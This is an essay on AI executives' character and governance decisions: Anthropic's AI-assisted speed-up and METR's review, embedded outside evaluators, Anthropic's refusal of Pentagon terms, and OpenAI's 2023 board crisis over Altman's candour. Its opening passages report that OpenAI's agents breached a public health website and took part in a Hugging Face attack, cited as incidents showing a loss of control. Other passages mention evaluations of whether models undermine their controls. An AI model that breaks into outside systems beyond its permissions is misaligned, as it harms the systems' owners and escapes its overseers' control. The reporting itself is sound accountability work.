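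Zuckerberg has long played down extreme risks from AI, yet Meta held back a model over safety, as OpenAI did two weeks later. When he disclosed the delay, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Leaders who disagree about the risk of extinction can apparently still agree that a particular model isn't ready to release. It is unclear how long Meta's delay lasted or how serious the problem was, and Zuckerberg mentioned it three days after Amodei's essay, when caution was good publicity.

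OpenAI was also late to disclose that its agents had breached a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the breach came out in a series of admissions that followed the news about Hugging Face. Anthropic's disclosure in July also covered break-ins that had begun three months earlier, so OpenAI was not the only company that was slow. A company may disclose late because it hid something or because it had not looked. Neither explanation is very reassuring, but only concealment would count against a leader's honesty.

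In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and he blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. If the count is accurate, the attack looks more like a result of how Altman and his managers ran the company than like bad luck.

### Did Anthropic slow down?

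Anthropic did not slow its own research after Amodei's essay, as far as outsiders can tell. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation for which it had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The researchers were confident that the cause was not faster growth in computing power. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself, which Anthropic's researchers were using as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

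Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate deserves much less weight than the benchmark scores, because it comes from interviews and informal polls, and people judge their own productivity poorly. The training dates matter more, because they suggest that Anthropic was probably still training a stronger model when its chief executive wrote that the industry must slow down. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

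Amodei did not break a promise by continuing, because he had committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators but had made limits on speed depend on agreement with other companies. Still, one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down was AI systems that help to improve themselves, and Anthropic was using such systems to go faster. Keeping the new models from customers avoided some risks of misuse, but not the risk from AI that helps to improve itself.

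Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR's researchers in and accepting an embarrassing report shortly before it sold shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of their conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would also help others go faster.

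Another leader would probably not have slowed down alone either. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its pauses all followed incidents or bad results. None of the five frontier developers has announced a research slowdown simply because its leader thinks the field is moving too fast.

### Were the promised evaluators in place?

In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had done this for one organisation, METR, with some limits. OpenAI had brought in evaluators for specific projects, but none had that much access.

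Anthropic and OpenAI both bargained over the terms first. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had written of "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible.

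The companies reasonably worried that someone working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. Secrets could also be stolen from METR, which disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the information a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

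Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove certain kinds of information. They can object in public to a removal, without revealing what they removed. Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out, so METR still depends a good deal on Anthropic's good faith.

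Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This is the clearest cost that either developer has accepted to keep the promise. But Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

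OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, sent six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Under the terms set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

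The other three projects are also narrow. METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, Transluce spends six weeks reviewing the company's own tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomed the work and the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI told its critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Apollo can at least tell the public what it could not examine.

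In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and outsiders can't settle who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they were, the dismissals reduced what evaluators could learn, whatever OpenAI's reason for them.

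Anthropic came much closer to keeping the promise than OpenAI did, but it also had less left to do. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and tested its internal monitoring in March 2026, before the break-ins. METR did not publish a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring until October. Amodei had also proposed the idea, so failing to carry it out would have embarrassed him more than Altman, who had endorsed it within hours, possibly without asking his staff what it would involve.

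### A customer Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best example of an AI executive refusing a powerful customer. The company had been a willing supplier. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February, that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He also said the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

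The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Amodei insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. He argued that mass surveillance would threaten basic liberties even where it was legal, because the government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was not reliable enough, but he said they might eventually prove critical for national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

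According to Amodei, officials threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use an emergency law to force it to remove the restrictions. He noted that it made little sense to call the company a danger and its product essential at the same time. He wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" and promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wished.

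The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments six months to phase them out, according to Firstpost's *'Unprecedented': Anthropic responds to Hegseth's directive calling company a 'supply chain risk'* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then carried out the threat to label the company a supply chain risk. In a statement reproduced in full in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), Hegseth accused Amodei of arrogance and duplicity and said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His main argument was that the President and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what their armed forces do.

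This argument has some merit. Few people would want a weapons maker to decide which battles its customers may fight, and a different chief executive might have restricted Claude for worse reasons. Amodei replied that he had never tried to interfere in particular operations and had only set general conditions on what he would sell. That distinction is real, but it is less clear for software than for a rifle, because a software maker can build the conditions into the product and change the product after the sale.

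Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal letter of 4 March was much narrower. Amodei explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. He also apologised for the angry tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover. Hegseth told Congress that the decision rested partly on a risk analysis and that no milder measure was available, according to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026).

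The courts have disagreed about the case. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate designation under another law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

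The refusal ended up costing Anthropic little. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of the company's annual sales, which Reuters put at $65 billion by the end of July. Some customers admired the company for refusing. But Amodei could not have known this in February. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his original announcement, Anthropic might have lost Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power and also work for the military.

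Readers of Peacock's post fairly questioned how principled the refusal was. One noted that Amodei objected to autonomous weapons only because they were unreliable, which left surveillance as his one stand on principle. Another noted that he had not objected to mass surveillance of foreigners. His position was narrower than his admirers tended to assume, but he stuck to it against a government that could do his company great damage.

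Other leaders dealing with the Pentagon mostly gave way. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's limits, yet OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth punished Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the principle of lawful use and relied on extra terms and technical safeguards to keep to those limits. After heavy criticism it renegotiated some of the wording, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, in a blog post that Hassabis co-signed. On this evidence, another chief executive in Amodei's place could well have signed.

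The comparison between Altman and Amodei isn't perfect. Altman negotiated after seeing what happened to a company that refused, and he may have believed that his terms gave Americans the same protection. Amodei also gave way to his competitors and resisted his government within one week, since the safety policy without the pledge to pause had taken effect on 24 February. This fits John Doris's view that people's traits are specific to particular situations.

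### Comparing leaders under similar pressure

If Amodei's character explains why Anthropic refused the Pentagon or gave evaluators more access, Anthropic would have decided differently under Altman. But Anthropic and OpenAI differ in more than their chief executives. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has since recruited many people who share their worries. Another leader might also have refused the Pentagon, to avoid a staff revolt. Amodei helped to choose those staff, so his character may still have mattered, though more through years of hiring than through courage in February.

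Herbst suggests that character matters in another way. He thinks each leader trusts himself to build the technology safely but distrusts the others, so they all keep racing even though they are frightened of what they are building. That could explain why no company slowed down on its own. It can't explain why one company signed a contract that another refused, because all the leaders supposedly share the trait.

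The decisions are also few, and they influenced one another. Altman promised evaluators because Amodei had just done so, and OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon depended on Anthropic's refusal, so the decisions are hardly independent evidence of the two men's characters. News coverage makes the sample less reliable, since a cautious executive's undisclosed decision not to train a model would not be reported. Even when a decision is public, outsiders seldom know whether the chief executive made it, approved it or only failed to object.

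Seymour Epstein's arithmetic is another reason for caution, because even a long record of someone's conduct predicts any single act only weakly. One brave refusal or one broken promise is even weaker evidence of what a leader will do next, especially if the next decision is as different as halting a training run.

We would learn much more from a company that changed its leader while the pressure on it stayed the same. Jones and Olken made this kind of comparison using countries whose leaders died. None of the five frontier developers changed its leader in 2026. The closest case on record is from November 2023, when OpenAI had two interim chief executives in five days, but neither stayed long enough to change what the company trained.

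## What happened when OpenAI's board judged its chief executive's honesty?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023 because it had stopped believing him. It agreed to take him back the following Tuesday, and the company had three chief executives in those five days. The board ran a non-profit whose charter put its duty to humanity first, and most of the directors held no shares in the company. No other frontier AI developer's board has removed its leader over his honesty, so this is the closest we have to a test of whether a board can do this.

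Altman had seemed to welcome the board's oversight. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that people shouldn't trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important for the board to be able to fire him.

### Five days in November

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to his sworn testimony of October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman, which happened after several directors left in 2023. The three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had been telling them, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would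 "find a way to make them disappear".

On 17 November these four dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was dismissed because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. Santa Monica Daily Press' *OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* called Altman's exit "mostly unexplained". Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

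The remaining executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, more or less, that it would be consistent. She had a point in principle, because a non-profit created to make AI benefit everyone might do more good by closing than by continuing badly, but her answer can't have reassured employees. By Sutskever's account, the directors also talked briefly with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

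The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon tried to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, contrary to what many outsiders had assumed.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left with him, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Employees could now resign without having to look for new jobs, and they would keep the same boss, colleagues and chips. Removing Altman from OpenAI therefore could not stop him building AI.

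More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many had a lot of money at stake. Press reports at the time described a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the shares would have been worth far less if the researchers had left. But money can't be the whole explanation. Some staff admired Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly, and people with doubts may have signed because nearly everyone around them had.

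Sutskever also signed the letter. He owned shares, but he testified that he hadn't worried about losing them. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said at trial he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

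### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board and published a short summary of the findings. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the full report.

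According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or what it told investors and customers. They acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. The lawyers found that the board was free to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

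This finding doesn't clear Altman, since conduct can justify dismissal without requiring it. The lawyers also found that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately given its reasons, one of which was that he had not been candid. The summary leaves out whether the directors were right about that, and it doesn't describe anything he had told them. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence. Still, both men had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a damning public report would have restarted the crisis.

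Toner gave some examples in a podcast in May 2024. She claimed that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she had put these claims in the November 2023 statement, employees could at least have argued about whether they were true.

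### What has come out since

Much more became public in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke with more than a hundred people and obtained Sutskever's memo and notes by Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about the article, Marantz said they had found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only many small episodes that added up.

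Some of the episodes are trivial. Altman apparently told colleagues he was a champion ping-pong player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Others are more serious. When Dario and Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI, Altman reportedly accused them of working against him and named another executive as his source. They called in the executive, who denied having said it, and Altman then denied making the accusation.

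Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's leaders had once considered a plan to play China, Russia and the United States off against each other for access to advanced AI, and that employees had threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas and came to nothing. If the report is accurate, it raises doubts about the leaders' judgement, but it isn't evidence that Altman lied.

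Later that April, Elon Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. His lawyers made Altman's honesty central to the case.

Murati gave the most specific evidence. She testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight.

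| Evidence | Kind | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Murati's memo to Altman, September 2022 | Document | "Constant panic" and changing priorities, but not lying |
| Sutskever's memo to the directors, 2023 | Document | What the board had in front of it, much of it second-hand |
| Dario Amodei's notes | Document, known through *The New Yorker* | How one senior colleague, later a rival, saw Altman |
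| Records of Altman's investments in companies that work with OpenAI | Documents | Possible conflicts of interest, but not that he hid them |
| Murati on the safety board | Sworn testimony | What Altman told her directly |
| Sutskever on conflicting promises to him and Pachocki | Sworn testimony | What Altman told him directly |
| Toner on the board's reasons | Sworn testimony | Why the directors acted, but not whether each complaint was true |
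| Colleagues who told *The New Yorker* they couldn't rely on what he said | Press report, partly from unnamed sources | That the complaint is common, though outsiders can't check each case |

These items are less independent than they look. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He also wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had this from Murati, who had heard it from another OpenAI executive, and he never asked that executive about it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham said in 2024 that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between it and OpenAI. Sutskever named several people who could confirm parts of his memo but spoke to none of them. He testified that it "didn't occur to me". He had not changed his mind about Altman, but he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is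 in such matters.

### Altman's answers and his accusers' interests

Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict of interest, and that he didn't believe he had misled people in business. He was less categorical with Farrow and Marantz, admitting that he had long been a people pleaser and that this had caused problems, though he said he had changed. He thought the ping-pong claim had probably been a joke.

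Two colleagues vouched for Altman, according to The Standard. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor, by then the board's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his investments and had sent a note listing his conflicts of interest before the board updated its policy on them. Both men still work with Altman and have an interest in OpenAI's good name.

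Altman's accusers have interests too. By 2026 Musk, Murati, Sutskever and Amodei were all running AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Toner was not, but she had other possible motives. Shortly before the dismissal she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever called this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. OpenAI's lawyer also brought up her past connection with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei.

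Farrow and Marantz found that some rivals had gone much further than exaggeration. People at competing companies and investment firms kept passing them a lurid rumour about Altman's private life. The two reporters investigated it for months and found no evidence. Some of the material came from intermediaries Musk had paid.

But several accusers complained about Altman before they became his rivals, so rivalry can't fully explain their accusations. Murati wrote her memo in 2022, two years before she left, and Sutskever wrote his while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Either might have hoped to gain power inside the company, and Murati did briefly get Altman's job, but she used it to try to bring him back. Sutskever still owns part of OpenAI and thinks the company is probably paying his legal fees, so he had a financial reason to speak more kindly of Altman.

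### What the jury decided

Before the verdict, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, so they didn't have to decide whom to believe. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that they answered only the verdict form's questions about timing.

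The jury's role was advisory, so its finding had no force until the judge adopted it. She did so the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she said she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" because so much evidence supported the jury's finding. She also dismissed a related claim against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal.

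Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity, or on whether Altman was honest. A verdict on the merits might not have settled his honesty either. The jurors would have had to decide whether Altman and Brockman's early dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether the two men had broken it, and whether they had unfairly enriched themselves. Altman could have won or lost on all of those questions whether or not he had lied to Murati about the safety board.

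### Did he mislead his colleagues?

Altman probably did tell colleagues conflicting things, at least sometimes. Murati and Sutskever, who both worked closely with him, have testified under oath about things he said to them directly, and one of them had complained to him in writing about his management long before the lawsuit. Murati's concern, quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), was that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Sutskever described the same behaviour, testifying that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

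Achiam's testimony does little to weaken this, because he could speak only about his own dealings with Altman, as he was careful to say. If a leader tells each person what they want to hear, most of them will think him honest until they compare what he told them.

Whether Altman meant to deceive anyone is harder to establish. Someone who hates to disappoint people may agree with two colleagues who disagree with each other, and believe himself both times. After a year of reporting, Farrow leaned towards this kind of explanation and doubted that Altman was the cold schemer some critics describe. His intent matters for how much we blame him, but less for whether colleagues could rely on him, because they had the same trouble either way.

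### Did it make any system less safe?

There is much less evidence on this. The model in Murati's account seems to be GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but he testified that he didn't know whether the model eventually went through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Nobody has shown that the model did any harm as a result.

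The episode can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. The directors may have thought the model itself was safe and still have minded that Altman gave a false account of its review. Toner made this kind of complaint in the podcast when she said that Altman's inaccurate information left the directors unable to tell how well the company's safety processes worked.

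A leader's dishonesty is therefore most dangerous when it concerns a check that other people depend on. Boeing's silence about the broken warning light on the 737 MAX mattered for the same reason. OpenAI's safety committee also depends on what the company's leaders tell it, and a false report could matter far more now than in 2023 because the models can do much more. This is a reason to worry about Altman's alleged conduct, but it doesn't show that his conduct caused any of OpenAI's later accidents.

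### Can a board act on a judgement of character?

OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive without proof of a crime or an accident. Even the lawyers whom the next board hired agreed that it had acted within its powers. In practice, the directors controlled the company only as long as its employees and those who supplied its chips cooperated.

The directors' evidence was also hard to use. Seymour Epstein's arithmetic supports their decision to look for a pattern of small acts. But while a board can explain a firing for theft in one sentence, to explain a pattern it has to publish a long list of incidents, each of which looks petty or arguable, and it may expose the colleagues who reported them. The directors chose not to publish such a list, so their staff had to weigh a vague accusation against an obvious and immediate loss.

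Secrecy caused the other main weakness. Sutskever feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would talk the board out of them, so nobody asked Altman for his side or questioned the witnesses in the memo. That fear was reasonable if Altman was as manipulative as they believed. But it meant they assumed he was guilty when they decided how to investigate him. Even Robert Oppenheimer got to hear and answer the charges against him in 1954.

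The directors could have done better without warning Altman much sooner. They could have questioned a few first-hand witnesses, written down their best-supported examples, and made sure that Murati would support the decision. She had supplied much of their evidence and was their choice to replace him, yet she supported his return. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports her testimony that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that the company had been at risk of falling apart. She also described her own issues with Altman as being about management, which is a much milder criticism than calling him unfit to run the company.

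I doubt that a better process would have been enough, because employees would still have had Nadella's offer and their shares. A clear account of the safety-board episode might have split the staff, especially the safety researchers. But many employees could have believed it and still decided that a company without Altman would be worse for them, and perhaps for the world, if most of its researchers went to Microsoft. The board could have prepared for this only by finding out beforehand what Microsoft would do, and Microsoft might then have warned Altman.

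The board's failed attempt to remove Altman seems to have changed him less than it changed the company. OpenAI got a larger board, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, but Murati told the court that Altman continued to lead as he had before. His present directors can still dismiss him, but they know that the last attempt failed and that most of the directors behind it left the board.

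Altman and Sutskever have both since given reasons not to rely on finding a better person. Altman testified that he and his co-founders had not wanted anyone to control human-level AI alone, "no matter how good their intents are". He was explaining why he had resisted Musk, but the principle applies equally to Altman himself. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of such AI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that a saint would find it very hard to get there. If he is right, the leaders whom boards most need to be able to remove will usually be the hardest to remove.

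## Can a person who fears a technology be justified in building it?

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman but could not prevent his return, so much still depends on how AI executives judge themselves. Several of them think AI might cause a catastrophe. They tend to justify building it by saying that they expect somebody to build it anyway and would rather it were somebody careful.

### The case for taking part

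The fullest statement of this reasoning is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic expected AI to keep improving fast, because developers were using far more computing power each year and larger models kept getting predictably better. It argued that researchers could not learn to make such models safe by studying much weaker ones. Some dangers may appear only in systems of nearly human ability, and some methods of control work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need access to one to prove it.

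A careful developer that leads the field might also influence its rivals. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, though both might have done so without Anthropic's example.

Good influence on the law is harder to find. Amodei has conceded that the measures Anthropic and other safety advocates have pushed for, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, "are not enough". In 2024 Anthropic persuaded California's lawmakers to drop a proposed state office for frontier models from the bill SB 1047, because it thought the office's mandate was too vague. William Saunders, who had recently resigned from OpenAI after three years on its safety research teams, objected in *Principles for the AGI Race* that this office could have recruited experts to represent the public when companies made risky decisions.

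Anthropic admitted in 2023 that safety research on the strongest models could speed up the release of dangerous ones. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won most of the public's attention, so the delay probably put Anthropic at a considerable disadvantage.

### The case as a calculation

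Some invented numbers show how the argument works and where it can fail. Suppose a founder believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if his company leads the field and 20 per cent if a rival does. If he stays out, the rival leads and the risk is 20 per cent. If he enters, he has a 25 per cent chance of leading, so the risk becomes

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

Entering lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to saving 200 million lives, and staying out to avoid complicity looks almost frivolous.

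But a new company also makes its rivals hurry. Suppose this adds 3 points to the risk, whoever leads:

0.25 × 13% + 0.75 × 23% = 20.5%

Now the founder has made the world half a point less safe by entering. In general, entering lowers the risk only if

g × (r − c) > s

where g is how much entering raises his chance of leading, r is the risk if a rival leads, c is the risk if he leads, and s is the risk that the extra hurry adds. In the table below, each row keeps the assumptions above it unless it changes them.

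| Assumption | Change in risk from entering |
|---|---|
| His company would be 10 points safer than the rival, and entering gives him a 25 per cent chance of leading | −2.5 points |
| Entering makes everyone hurry, which adds 3 points | +0.5 points |
| His safety methods spread and take 1 point off everyone's risk | −0.5 points |
| His company would really be only 5 points safer than the rival | +0.75 points |

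The founder's decision goes from right to wrong and back again because of differences that nobody could measure.

All the inputs are guesses, though some are better than others. A founder can estimate his chance of leading from the money and talent he can attract. There is also some evidence that new entrants make others hurry. OpenAI's founders had wanted a safer alternative to Google, yet when they launched ChatGPT, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks and rushed to release competing products. The figures of 10 and 20 per cent rest on much less evidence. To estimate the gap between them, the founder has to compare a company that doesn't exist yet with one he has left or never worked at.

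Whether a person is justified in building a technology he fears also depends on whom he displaces. Taking the lead from another careful company doesn't reduce the risk, and hiring away a rival's most careful people makes that rival more dangerous. Anthropic's founders took some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers with them, and OpenAI still had a good chance of leading.

### When every founder thinks he is the safest

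Suppose three founders are each considering entering a field with one existing company. All four companies would in fact carry the same 20 per cent risk, but each founder believes his own would carry only 10 per cent. Each correctly expects his entry to add 1 percentage point of risk through extra hurry, but still thinks he will lower the risk by 1.5 points overall. All three enter. Because the companies are equally risky, it makes no difference which one leads, and nothing offsets the extra hurry. The risk rises from 20 to 23 per cent, while each founder still sincerely believes that the world would be worse off without him.

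This can happen even if people are not biased on average. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If many people separately judge whether to do something that any one of them could do alone, the person with the most favourable estimate will go ahead, even when most others rightly think it is a bad idea. So the people who start AI companies for safety's sake will tend to be those who overestimated how much good they would do. A founder could partly correct for this by asking how many equally well-informed people had the same opportunity and turned it down.

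OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began roughly in this way. Elon Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google, which owned DeepMind. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI by then, launched xAI in 2023. Some of these founders may have been right about their rivals, but each new company added a competitor.

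### "If I don't, someone else will"

Most people who work on AI fill posts that someone else would otherwise fill, so they can use a simpler defence than founders can. According to the replaceability argument, taking part in a harmful project does no harm if someone else would have done the same work. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defended arms exports this way in 2002, in a remark quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*.

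The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his small children suffer because his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who would probably push the research faster than George would. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would tell George to take the job.

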